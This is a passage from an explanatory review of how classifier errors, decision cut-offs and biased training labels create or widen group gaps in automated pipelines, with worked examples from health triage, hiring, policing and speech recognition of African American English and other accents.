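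The comparison over time is better supported because Liu and colleagues checked it using the public's share of speaking time. The classifier's true positive rate, weighted by speaking time, was 57% in 2017–19, 77% in 2020–21 and 64% in 2022–23. After correction with separate error rates for each period, the public's share fell from 38.0% before the pandemic to 16.7% during it, and the two 95% intervals did not overlap. Without correction, it fell only from 23.9% to 15.7%, because the classifier had missed more of the public's speaking time in the earlier period.

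### Drifting error rates and biased gold labels

A correction can also go wrong because the classifier improves. Suppose an update lets it find 80% of the people in need in group B instead of 60%. The flag rate rises from 27% to 35%, closer to the true 40%. But a service that still corrects with the old rates would calculate (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 55%, overstating the group's need by 15 points. More labels from before the update would only make this wrong figure look more certain. The service needs to keep labeling a few new messages, chosen at random from each group's current messages.

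The trusted labels may be wrong too. If the experts also struggle with group B's dialect and overlook a fifth of the people in need, the estimate from prediction-powered inference will converge to 32% for group B, and checking more messages won't correct it. The estimated gap to group A would be 2 points instead of 10.

In the city council study, three annotators labelled each speaker and often disagreed. Liu and colleagues reason that the classifier's true accuracy must be higher than measured, since some of its apparent mistakes are really the annotators'. This holds if the classifier and the annotators err independently. If a brief, informal remark by an official misleads both, their shared mistake counts as correct, and the measured accuracy is too high. The annotators were also told to choose "member of the public" when in doubt, which tends to make them mislabel officials as members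 of the public rather than the reverse.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes correcting the model's labels in two steps. Ordinary annotators check a random sample of documents, and an expert rechecks a random part of that sample. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, this kept the confidence intervals valid and reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The expert can concentrate on cases where the annotators disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because two people can make the same mistake. The method still treats the expert's judgment as the truth.

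*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows that three or more imperfect labels for each text can replace trusted labels when none exist. The method assumes that, among texts with the same true label and the same measured features, such as length or style, one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Three classifiers that all misread group B's dialect would meet this condition only if the measured features captured the dialect.

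### The missed people are still missing

None of these methods identifies which people the classifier misjudged. In design-based supervised learning, a replacement value such as 8.2 or −1.8 is meaningful only as part of an average, not for a single person. Egami and colleagues therefore say their method does not cover cases that require classifying individual documents.

In the worked example, if the service sends group B's 114 visits to flagged people, about 101 will reach somebody in need, compared with 84 of 94 before. All the extra help goes to people the classifier had already flagged.

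## Does the downstream decision rule shrink a gap or widen it?

The same noisy score can favour either of two equally deserving groups, depending on the rule that turns it into decisions. Suppose a model scores symptom severity from people's messages, and true severity has the same distribution in groups A and B, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores have classical measurement error, and their reliability (another name for the attenuation factor) is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, perhaps because the model was trained on less text in group B's dialect.

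One planner visits everyone with a score above 1. Group B's scores are more spread out because they contain more error, so 24% of them are above the cut-off, compared with 19% in group A.

A more careful planner first works out the best estimate of each person's true severity:

best estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Both group averages are 0, so a score of 2 becomes an estimate of 1.6 in group A but only 1.0 in group B. Now group B's estimates are the less spread out, and fewer of them exceed 1. With a lenient cut-off of −1, the order reverses under both rules:

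| Rule | Group A passes | Group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 1 | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Best estimate above 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Score above −1 | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Best estimate above −1 | 86.8% | 92.1% |

The careful planner makes fewer visits, but that does not explain the reversal. If the first planner raised the cut-off on the score to 1.58, both would make the same number of visits, and the first would pass 7.9% of group A and 13.2% of group B, which are the careful planner's rates with the groups swapped.

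Pass rates also don't measure whether visits reach the people with the most severe cases. About 16% of each group has a true severity above 1. The first planner reaches 78% of these people in group A and 68% in group B, so it misses a larger share of severe cases in group B even though it passes a larger share of that group overall. More than half of its visits in group B go to people whose scores overstated their severity. Using the best estimate wastes fewer visits, but reaches only 64% of the severe cases in group A and 33% in group B.

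### Why equal averages do not survive a cut-off

This arithmetic comes from economics. Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, considered employers who judge applicants by an imperfect test and by their group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated his model. If employers pay each worker the best estimate of their productivity, two equally productive groups earn the same on average, however unreliable the test is for one of them. High scorers in the less reliably measured group earn less than people with the same scores in the other group, and low scorers earn more. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that the model described economic discrimination. They also objected to Phelps's assumption that the test was more reliable for Black workers, since there was evidence that a standard college admission test predicted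 Black students' grades less well.

Even when two groups have equal average estimates, people with high true severity are underestimated more in the badly measured group. In the example above, people with a true severity of 2 get an average estimate of 1.6 in group A and 1.0 in group B. People at −2 get −1.6 and −1.0, so the errors at the two extremes cancel in each group's average but still affect the people there.

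A cut-off upsets even that balance. Aigner and Cain describe a version of the model, which they credit to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, in which employers hire only from the top of the range. The badly measured group still has an advantage among low scorers, but this doesn't help them because employers don't hire low scorers. In the extreme case, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, so everyone in the second group gets the average estimate. If the cut-off is just above average, employers hire about half of the first group and none of the second. If it is just below average, they hire everyone in the second. Aigner and Cain thought this version fitted college admissions better than most labour markets.

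Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike uncertainty and lower their estimates to allow for it. In the example, the variance of true severity given the score is 0.2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so a cautious planner would deduct more from group B's estimates. They doubted that the deduction could be large in practice, because big firms can spread the risk over many workers, less cautious employers would bid wages up, and a large deduction would make it profitable to develop a better test.

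Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, explains that two equally productive groups receive equal average pay if pay rises in a straight line with the best estimate of each worker's productivity. If pay rises ever more steeply, the better-measured group earns more on average, because its estimates are more spread out and more of them reach the steep part. Onuchic also describes a 2021 result by Chambers and Echenique, which implies that for any two groups with the same skills but different signals, there is some set of tasks for which a firm would pay them differently on average. The health service would treat the two groups equally on average if staff time rose in a straight line with estimated severity, but generally not if it used an all-or-nothing visit.

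### How a cut-off enlarges a small gap

A cut-off can turn nearly equal scores into a large gap, even when the scores contain no group-dependent error. *Mind the Gap*, by Plecko and Bareinboim, opens with the example of a firm that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. A model whose only input is gender scores every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the firm then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

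This is the most accurate yes-or-no rule available, but it matches the old hiring decisions for only 51% of applicants. If the firm instead hired each applicant at random, with a probability equal to their score, it would match them 50% of the time and the gap would stay at 2 points. The cut-off therefore gains one point of accuracy but widens the gap by 98 points. Similarly, the planner that sent all 200 visits to group B because of a tiny difference in averages produced a large disparity for a small gain.

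Plecko and Bareinboim call the difference between the decision (1 or 0) and the score the margin complement. It is +0.49 for men and −0.49 for women, so

gap in decisions = gap in scores + gap in margin complements = 2 + 98 points

The second term can also be negative. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both pass a cut-off of 0.5, so the 0.3 gap between them disappears in the decisions.

They then split both terms by cause. Group membership can affect a decision directly, through something it influences, such as education, or because both are linked to a third factor, such as neighbourhood. Suppose 50% of women and 60% of men have a degree. The firm's past hiring rate was 10% for women without a degree, with 5 points more for men and 50 points more for anyone with a degree. It therefore hired 35% of women and 45% of men, and half of the 10-point gap came directly from gender. A cut-off of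 0.5 selects exactly the people with a degree. The result depends on whether the qualification is all-or-nothing:

| Part of the gap | In the scores | In decisions, degree or no degree | In decisions, qualification on a sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from gender | 5 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Through the qualification | 5 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Total | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |

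With a yes-or-no degree, the total gap does not change, so an audit of the total would find that the cut-off had done nothing. In fact it has removed the direct effect of gender and doubled the effect of education. The last column replaces the degree with experience spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from 0.1 to 1.1 among men. (Plecko and Bareinboim's formulas give this last result, although their text describes a yes-or-no PhD.)

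The split matters in law because US employers can defend a practice that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions of this defence. Under weak business necessity, a firm may pass on a gap that already exists in real outcomes, for example because of differences in education, but may not let the cut-off add to it. Under strong business necessity, the firm may also let the cut-off add to the gap. Their method assumes that the score is the best possible prediction and that the analyst has the causal diagram right. A classifier that misses more people in one group would add a further gap.

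### When the next model learns from earlier decisions

Many downstream rules are models, often trained on data from people's earlier decisions. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it.

Their model applies when a decision determines whether anyone learns the truth. For example, a nurse finds out whether a person was in need only if she visits them. Suppose groups A and B each have 300 people whose written records look identical. From a phone call, the nurse can tell that in each group 100 people have a 20% chance of being in need, 100 have a 50% chance and 100 have an 80% chance. She visits people in group A if the chance is at least 40%, but she is biased against group B and requires at least 70%. She therefore visits 200 people in group A, of whom 130 turn out to be in need, and 100 people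 in group B, of whom 80 do.

A model that sees only the written records and the person's group can learn from these visits in three ways:

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B | Effect of the nurse's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need, among people she visited | 65% | 80% | Reversed |
| Her decision to visit, among everyone | 67% | 33% | Inherited |
| Visited and found in need, among everyone | 43% | 27% | Inherited |

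The true share in need is 50% in both groups. In the first row, the nurse's bias makes the model favour group B, because she visited only the few people there who sounded very ill. In the other two rows, her decision is part of the label, so the model learns her reluctance to visit group B. The last row fills in missing data by counting unvisited people as not in need, a practice that Rambachan and Roth note is common in some medical applications.

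Their main example is police searches, where bias means searching Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. These searches find contraband less often, so a model trained on the results predicts a lower risk for Black pedestrians. In the proof, the predicted risk among people searched equals the true average risk plus the average extra suspicion that led officers to search them. When officers search a group on weaker suspicion, that second average is smaller, so the predicted risk is lower.

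A reversal does not correct the model's errors. The model in the first row overestimates need in both groups, and by more in group B. The result also implies that when decision-makers deliberately favour a group, a model trained on the outcomes of their choices will tend to be harsher on that group.

Rambachan and Roth demonstrated the effect with records of more than 350,000 searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They discarded some searches to simulate officers with different amounts of bias, and hid the officers' stated reason for each stop from the models. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians grew, a model that predicted whether a searched person had contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether a person would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, put more of them there.

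For a reversal to occur, the truth must become known only after a favourable decision (or, for the police, a search), the decision-maker must know something relevant that the model doesn't, and the bias must consist of a different bar for each group. If the nurse knew nothing beyond the written record, her bar would affect how many people she visited but not how ill they were compared with others who had the same record. The proof also requires accurate outcomes, so it would fail if an officer planted evidence or if a nurse visited people in group B but misunderstood their symptoms. Finally, the model must be able to use group membership or infer it from other data; otherwise, the effect may go either way.

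### Recovering from wrong labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study the case where the labels are wrong, which Rambachan and Roth leave out. They ask whether a fairness requirement can make a model more accurate by stopping it from learning the errors.

Suppose each group has 200 people, 100 of them in need. The best possible rule flags 100 people in each group, of whom 80 are in need, and leaves out 100, of whom 20 are. In group A the training labels are right. In group B, half of the people in need have the label "not in need". Only 40 of the 100 people whom the rule should flag in group B now have the label "in need", so a model that simply minimizes its errors does better by flagging nobody there:

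| Rule | Errors on the training labels | Errors on the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 110 | 80 |
| Best rule in A, flag nobody in B | 90 | 140 |
| Flag nobody in either group | 150 | 200 |

Requiring equal opportunity on the training labels excludes the second rule, which flags 80% of the people labelled "in need" in group A and 0% in group B. The best rule meets the requirement because it flags 80% in both groups (80 of 100 people in A and 40 of 50 in B). Flagging no one in either group would also meet it, but would cause too many errors in group A, where the labels are right. The best rule has the fewest errors on the training labels among the rules that remain, and the share of people misjudged falls from 35% to 20%.

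For mislabelling of this kind, Blum and Stangl prove that the method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

where r is the share of people who belong to group B, η is the error rate of the best rule and ν is the share of group B's people in need who have the wrong label. In the example the left side is 0.2. A smaller group B makes success more likely, because the model then loses more by giving up on group A. If group B is at most a quarter of the data and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, any amount of mislabelling is survivable.

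Other fairness requirements can do worse. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, but on these labels the best rule has a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B, because many of its correct flags in group B are counted as false positives. Equalized odds would therefore exclude the rule that the service wants. If people in need are missing from group B's data instead of mislabelled, equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity, but requiring equal flag rates fails. Reweighting group B's data until it has the same share of positive labels as group A's fixes either problem alone, but not always both together.

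The health service in the worked example could not rely on this method, because the proof assumes that both groups have the same level of need and that the best rule flags equal shares of each. With needs of 30% and 40%, a rule that was wrong for a random 20% of people in each group would have true positive rates of 44% and 67%, so it would fail equal opportunity. The proof also assumes that the wrong labels fall at random among people in need. This would not hold if the classifier mostly missed people who write in a strong dialect, and a model trained on its labels could learn to miss these people too while still treating the rest of group B well.

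### A fitted model with a larger gap than its data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report a model that worsened the bias in its training data. They used about 60,800 records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They split the scores into high and low risk and trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict each person's label.

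The article measures the gap with the disparate impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the other's, so 1 means no gap. For Black people compared with everyone else, the ratio fell from 0.48 in the data to 0.38 in the model's predictions. The article's text is inconsistent about which rate is the numerator, but according to a footnote, Black people were 2.07 times as likely to have a high-risk label in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. For Hispanic people, the ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.52.

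Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this happens because models maximize accuracy on a biased outcome, such as rearrest. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because the labels were COMPAS's own scores, not arrests. The cut-off is a more likely cause. A well-fitted regression's average probability for each group should roughly match that group's rate in the training data, or understate the gap between groups if race isn't an input. Turning each probability into "high" or "low" can then widen the gap, as it did for the hiring firm. This is a guess, because the article doesn't compare the probabilities with the labels.

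The experiment shows that an ordinary model can widen a gap, but it is weaker evidence about COMPAS itself, because the actual formula is secret and the regression is a stand-in that learned from its output. The article also gives two cut-offs for high risk, a score of 6 in the text and 5 in the appendix. It attributes 20.6% of the bias in the output to the model, but that figure is the increase relative to the bias in the data. As a share of the bias in the output, it would be about 17%. The ratio also isn't directly comparable with the four-fifths rule, because it compares high-risk labels and the rule concerns favourable decisions.

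A difference is easier to trace back to individual errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, study automated marking of science answers by pupils who are still learning English. They define bias amplification as the gap in the model's predictions minus the gap in the labels, and show that it equals

(false positives in A − false positives in B) + (false negatives in B − false negatives in A)

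with each term a share of the whole group and A the group with more high marks. Using true need as the label, the classifier in the worked example shifts the comparison by 0.5 + 13 = 13.5 points in group A's favour. Wang and colleagues blame scarcity for the misses in marking. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of their data, so a model that minimizes its average error has little reason to get them right.

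### An even-handed last stage

A final stage that treats everyone alike can still pass on an earlier gap. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates this with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a firm that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule applied equally to Black and White employees. But fewer Black employees had diplomas, partly because of discrimination in schools, and having a diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job.

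Bohren and colleagues divide total discrimination, the gap between equally qualified people in different groups, into two parts. Direct discrimination arises because the decision-maker treats people differently by group when everything else they can see is the same. The rest is systemic discrimination, which reaches the decision through things like diplomas, references and test scores.

If the planner in the worked example visits everyone with a flag, it does not discriminate directly, and the whole 30-point gap it passes on from the classifier is systemic. If it also looks at group membership and visits 80% of flagged people in group A but 60% in group B, the final rates are 72% and 36%. This 36-point gap can be split in two ways. If the classifier had flagged 90% of the people in need in group B, as it did in group A, 54% of them would get a visit, which makes 18 points direct and 18 systemic.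 If the planner had instead visited 80% of the people actually flagged in group B, the final rate there would be 48%, which makes 12 points direct and 24 systemic. If the planner produced the same final rates by favouring addresses near the clinic, without looking at group membership, all 36 points would be systemic.

The split also depends on what "equally qualified" means. Comparing only people with the same flag would make the even-handed planner look faultless. Bohren and colleagues want researchers to state which qualification they have chosen, since a gap may come from the evidence about people or from the qualification itself. A classifier that misreads group B's messages distorts the evidence. Discrimination that keeps people out of training leaves them with fewer real skills, so even a perfectly accurate test would show a gap.

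Hiring managers rated three sets of CVs in an experiment that separated direct discrimination from the effect of earlier discrimination on work experience. Set A had typically White names and the experience that White applicants would have gained, based on an earlier study of hiring. Set B had typically Black names and the same experience. Set C had typically Black names and the lesser experience that Black applicants would have gained after discrimination by earlier employers. The managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B, which measures direct discrimination, was small and not statistically significant. Almost all of the gap came from the missing experience, even though the managers knew that earlier discrimination had caused it.

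Another of their experiments used a small pipeline of people. Workers completed tasks, recommenders predicted each worker's performance from a noisy signal, and evaluators made their own predictions from the recommenders' assessments. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups and biased the signal up for one group and down for the other. Recommenders who knew this and had a financial reason to correct for it removed only part of the bias. Evaluators with the same knowledge made no significant adjustment for group, apparently assuming that the recommenders had already corrected for the bias.

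Earlier and later discrimination can also reinforce each other. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment on several rounds of hiring. Racial discrimination was greater against inexperienced applicants, which made it harder for them to get the experience that employers in later rounds valued highly.

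## What do language and speech pipelines show about group gaps?

Language software provides unusually direct evidence about group gaps in pipelines, because researchers can replace an automatic transcript with a human one and rerun the next step. Much of this research concerns African American English, a dialect spoken by millions of people in the United States, with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Not all African Americans speak it, and some people who aren't African American do.

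Suppose a speaker of this dialect contacts the health service in the worked example. If she writes, software may first check whether her message is in English. If she phones, a speech recogniser turns her words into text. Other components then analyse the text's grammar and classify the message as urgent or not. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly one at a time and on different people.

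### Messages that vanish before the analysis

Analysts of social media often run a language identifier first and discard every message it does not classify as English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested four identifiers on 20,000 tweets from 2013. They did not know the users' race, so they used a statistical model, based on tweet locations and census data, to identify wording typical of Black and of White neighbourhoods. Half the tweets had wording typical of each. Nearly all the tweets they checked by hand were in English, so a good identifier should have classified almost all of the sample as English.

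| Share classified as English (Black-associated wording, White-associated wording) | Up to 5 words | More than 15 words |
|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0%, 70.8% | 96.2%, 99.8% |
| IBM | 62.8%, 77.9% | 98.0%, 99.6% |
| Microsoft | 87.6%, 94.2% | 99.5%, 99.9% |
| Twitter's own | 54.0%, 73.7% | 98.5%, 95.1% |

The popular program langid.py classified the tweet "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. In the tweet, "den" means "then" and "finna" means "about to". Because the program's confidence was so high, an English-only filter would have discarded the tweet even if it kept doubtful cases.

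This stage selects which messages reach later stages, so its effect on them follows from the pass rates. Twitter's identifier would reduce the ratio of short messages with Black-associated wording to the other group's short messages by 27% (1 − 54.0/73.7), and Microsoft's would reduce it by 7%. Blodgett and O'Connor calculated the 27% but did not confirm it with an analysis of opinions. Of the tweets with Black-associated wording, 41.7% had five words or fewer, so Twitter's identifier would have dropped about 19% of all tweets with that wording through its errors on short ones alone. An analyst who then tested the next component on the surviving messages would see no sign of this loss.

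Twitter's figures come from the identifier it used in 2013, and IBM's and Microsoft's figures are from 2017, so they don't show how well current identifiers work.

### Speech recognition in 2020 and now

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) transcribed interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans using systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

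If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' clips had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers'. The ratio between the groups rises from 1.8 to 14, so here too a cut-off enlarges the gap.

The recordings came from separate projects. The Black speakers were in North Carolina, Washington and Rochester, New York, and the White speakers were in California, so region and recording conditions could explain some of the gap. But dialect clearly mattered too. In Rochester, where the speakers used few features of African American English, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. Pronunciation seems to have caused more errors than grammar, since the gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) also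 found that the dialect's pronunciation features make errors more likely, and that younger speakers had higher error rates than older ones.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine systems on about 26,000 recordings of Americans who all read the same sentences aloud. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every system. Here are two of the nine beside the 2020 average:

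| | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five systems, 2020 | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2026 test | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3, 2026 test | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate of the nine models. Compared with 2020, the difference between the groups' error rates is much smaller, but the ratio is much larger. Errors fell partly because this test used sentences read aloud, which are easier to transcribe than interviews. Reading also stops people from using the dialect's own grammar, so the test gives little evidence of how well the models transcribe sentences that use it, such as those with "finna".

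Ginjala and colleagues take the last row as a sign that larger versions of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, have narrowed the racial gap, but the gap seems small mainly because Whisper does badly for both Black and White speakers. The White speakers' error rate of 9.4% is above Whisper's overall average of 7.8%, and the paper's ratios imply that the best-served ethnic group had an error rate of only about 3.3%.

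The recordings, which come from a dataset called Fair-Speech, may also exaggerate some gaps. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) argues that the dataset's subgroups are probably badly balanced, because error rates vary between age groups of middle-aged adults for no plausible reason. The gap between men and women is also suspiciously large. On Fair-Speech, one system in Ginjala and colleagues' test had an error rate 2.4 times as high for one gender as for the other, while no system exceeded a ratio of 1.12 on another dataset. The ranking of Black speakers is consistent across all nine systems, but the ratio of 3.0 is less reliable.

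Gaps for other accents have not reliably closed over time either. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on second-language and regional accents, though not on African American English. The gap between standard English and the worst-served accent in each dataset narrowed significantly in only two of the eight datasets.

Tests like these use recordings that researchers collected, whereas a deployed service receives speech that people have already adapted to the machine. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States, who described exaggerating their pronunciation and switching to a more standard dialect. It also cites research in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much trouble said they would never go back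 to them. A service that measures errors only in its own call records would miss both the effort people make to be understood and the people who stopped using it.

### Grammar and meaning

After speech is transcribed, a parser may work out the grammar. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies in which parsers and similar tools performed poorly on African American English. In Finkel and colleagues' example, parsing errors took 11 points off the next component's score. Together these findings suggest that a dialect gap in parsing would carry over into later steps, but this is an inference from separate studies, and the 11-point loss was measured on text in general, not by comparing dialects.

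To test classifiers, Ziems and colleagues rewrote standard English test sentences with 11 features of the dialect, so that "He doesn't have a camera" became "He don't have no camera". The rewriting keeps the meaning and the correct answer the same. Fluent speakers judged 2,556 of the rewritten sentences and, by majority vote, accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes for each feature they checked. Models did worse on the rewritten tests, and the dialect must have caused the drop because nothing else had changed. The drop may be smaller for real messages, because people use these features far less densely than the rewritten sentences do.

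### What a transcription gap does to the next task

The closest real counterpart to the worked example is *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024), a study of home visits. It compared human and automatic transcripts of five Black and five White patients talking to nurses from a New York home-care organisation. The most accurate recogniser, Amazon's general-purpose service, had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients.

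Zolnoori and colleagues then ran both kinds of transcript through a program that counts words in categories such as emotion, risk and negation, because such counts can reveal signs of mental and neurological illness. Amazon's service added words about emotion and risk that patients had not said and dropped negations, both mostly for Black patients. In some other categories, such as words about social life, the distortion was slightly greater for White patients. The service's medical version tended to add negations instead. The transcription gap therefore carried over into the word counts, but its size and direction varied by category and product.

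The study reports only word counts, so any effect on patients' care is an inference. Ten patients are also too few to determine how large the gap is in general.

A larger experiment went all the way to the final answer, though with artificial voices. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, had software read 3,000 questions aloud in four English accents, transcribed the recordings with Whisper and passed the transcripts to a chatbot that searches a set of documents. The chatbot also answered from the original text. The table shows how much its score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell when it had to use a transcript:

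| Set of questions | Word error rate (US, Nigerian voice) | Loss with simple search (US, Nigerian) | Loss with complex search (US, Nigerian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.4%, 14.5% | 4.3, 10.4 | 4.2, 14.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13.6%, 17.1% | 6.9, 13.7 | 8.3, 19.5 |
| MuSiQue | 5.2%, 7.9% | 1.8, 4.3 | 4.2, 7.2 |

The gap between the voices was wider in scores than in transcription errors. The Nigerian voice had 1.3 to 1.5 times the word error rate of the US voice, but 1.7 to 3.4 times the loss in score. The gap was usually larger with the complex search, which follows links between names and rewrites the question up to three times. If the transcript contains a wrong name, each new search builds on it. In one question, the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" became "Honourable Peter Vijay". A simpler method still found a partial answer through the word "Vijay", but the complex search kept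 using the wrong name and failed completely.

Even so, the complex search gave better answers than the simple one for every voice. On 2WikiMultiHopQA with the Nigerian voice, the complex search scored 45 and the simple search scored 33. Switching to the simple search would narrow the gap but make the answers worse for everybody.

Bao used one synthetic voice per accent and says that the experiment is not a fairness audit. The experiment shows how a chatbot can magnify a difference in transcription, but not how real Nigerian speakers would fare. They may fare worse, since Whisper's word error rate on 500 recordings of real Nigerian speech was 29%.

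Other pipelines can shrink a gap. In *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*, a study of German dialects, a recogniser sometimes transcribed dialect speech as standard German, which the classifier for users' requests could handle well. For Swiss German, the closer the transcript was to standard German, the better the pipeline did compared with a classifier that worked from written text. Bad transcripts also often kept the words that showed what a speaker wanted. But a recogniser may turn dialect into nonsense instead, so a pipeline won't always shrink the gap.

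*SD-QA* (2021), which tests question answering with recordings of real dialect speakers, also found a few cases where worse transcripts did not lead to worse answers. Automatic transcripts made the answers worse in almost all cases, but slightly better for both of its Bengali dialects. In English, recognisers adapted to each region produced better transcripts than a general recogniser, but the average score for short answers was the same.

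Repairing the transcript also fails to remove bias that comes from a later component. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reran toxicity classifiers on corrected transcripts. The classifiers became more accurate overall, but they wrongly flagged harmless speech that mentioned a social group about as often as before. The groups here are the ones mentioned, not the speakers' own. This fits the earlier result with Perspective, which was more likely to label a harmless written comment toxic if its author had mentioned their own race.

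### People as the last stage

Sometimes people read a transcript directly. In *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), 207 people in the United States watched talks by speakers with various accents. The subtitles were either accurate or faulty. Faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the talk, and there was no detectable difference in this effect between accents.

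The viewers were therefore an even-handed last stage, like the planner that visits everyone with a flag. Speakers whose accents cause more subtitle errors would still get lower ratings, because they would receive the same penalty more often. This inference combines the experiment with error rates from other studies, and Kadoma and colleagues did not test it directly.

The stakes are higher in hiring. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), Koenecke says many of the largest US companies use HireVue, which transcribes applicants' recorded answers and scores them. She warns that a biased speech model leads to different outcomes for different people. HireVue replied that its assessments help ensure it judges candidates only on job-related criteria. A gap in transcription accuracy between groups is a good reason to check the scores, but it can't show by itself whether there is a gap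 in scores or how large it is. To find out, someone has to score the same interviews from correct transcripts and compare the results by group.

### Why word error rate is a poor guide

Suppose a patient says, "Um, I am not in pain today." A recogniser that drops "um" and one that drops "not" both have a word error rate of 14%, but only dropping "not" reverses the meaning.

Averages conceal this problem. Across all of Bao's combinations of accent, question set and search method, the word error rate predicted the average loss in score rather well, with a correlation of 0.88. It was much less use for telling which questions would fail. Even among questions from the Nigerian voice with at least a fifth of their words wrong, only 25% to 38% went from a right answer to a wrong one, depending on the search method. With simple search on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 87% to 94% of the failures involved a damaged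 name, and at most 1% involved only small errors in words like "the" and "of". (A program sorted the errors by rough rules, such as treating a run of capitalised words as a name.)

The group with more word errors overall can have fewer errors in names. In the home-care recordings, both Amazon services had higher word error rates for Black patients but made more mistakes with names for White patients. A later component that only looked for the names of medicines might therefore work less well for White patients. The medical version of the service also had a higher overall word error rate than the general version, but it missed 10 of 21 medical names while the general version missed 13. This sample is small, but it shows that the two measures can rank the services differently.

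Which words matter depends on the task. A system that looks for urgent symptoms can ignore "um", but a system that screens for dementia may need it, because hesitations and repetitions can be signs of cognitive decline. It is unclear which patients would suffer more from these errors, because Zolnoori and colleagues report more errors in filler words for Black patients in their results section but say in their discussion that the systems did better for these patients.

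The word error rate also counts obvious and plausible mistakes the same way. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper-large-v3 inserted unspoken words much more often for Indian accents than for American ones. Some of the insertions were endless repetitions, which a later component could learn to detect. Others were fluent inventions, such as "go and see what happens" for "grow sea monkeys", which a classifier could not recognize as wrong from the new phrase alone. Whisper-large-v3 also had a higher word error rate on Indian accents than the much smaller Whisper-small, at 19.0% against 17.6%.

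Finally, every word error rate is measured against a human transcript, which can itself be wrong. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (2021) describes urban transcribers who corrected rural speakers' grammar even after being told not to. The recognisers had written down what the speakers said, so they appeared to make more errors for rural speakers. A careful check of the transcripts removed the gap. The home-care researchers had their own trained staff transcribe the speech after finding that outside transcription services got 14% of the words wrong.

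Without human transcripts, researchers can't tell whether transcription errors caused a study's result. This limits *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models*, which looked for links between what people talk about and how depressed they are. Depression can change how people speak, so it may also change how many errors a speech recogniser makes. The paper acknowledges that this difference in errors could have contributed to the links it found.

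### Does a model inherit bias from an earlier one?

Developers usually build a language or speech model by taking a large model already trained on general data and adapting it to their task with a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. This is also a chain, since any bias in the original model may carry over into the adapted one.

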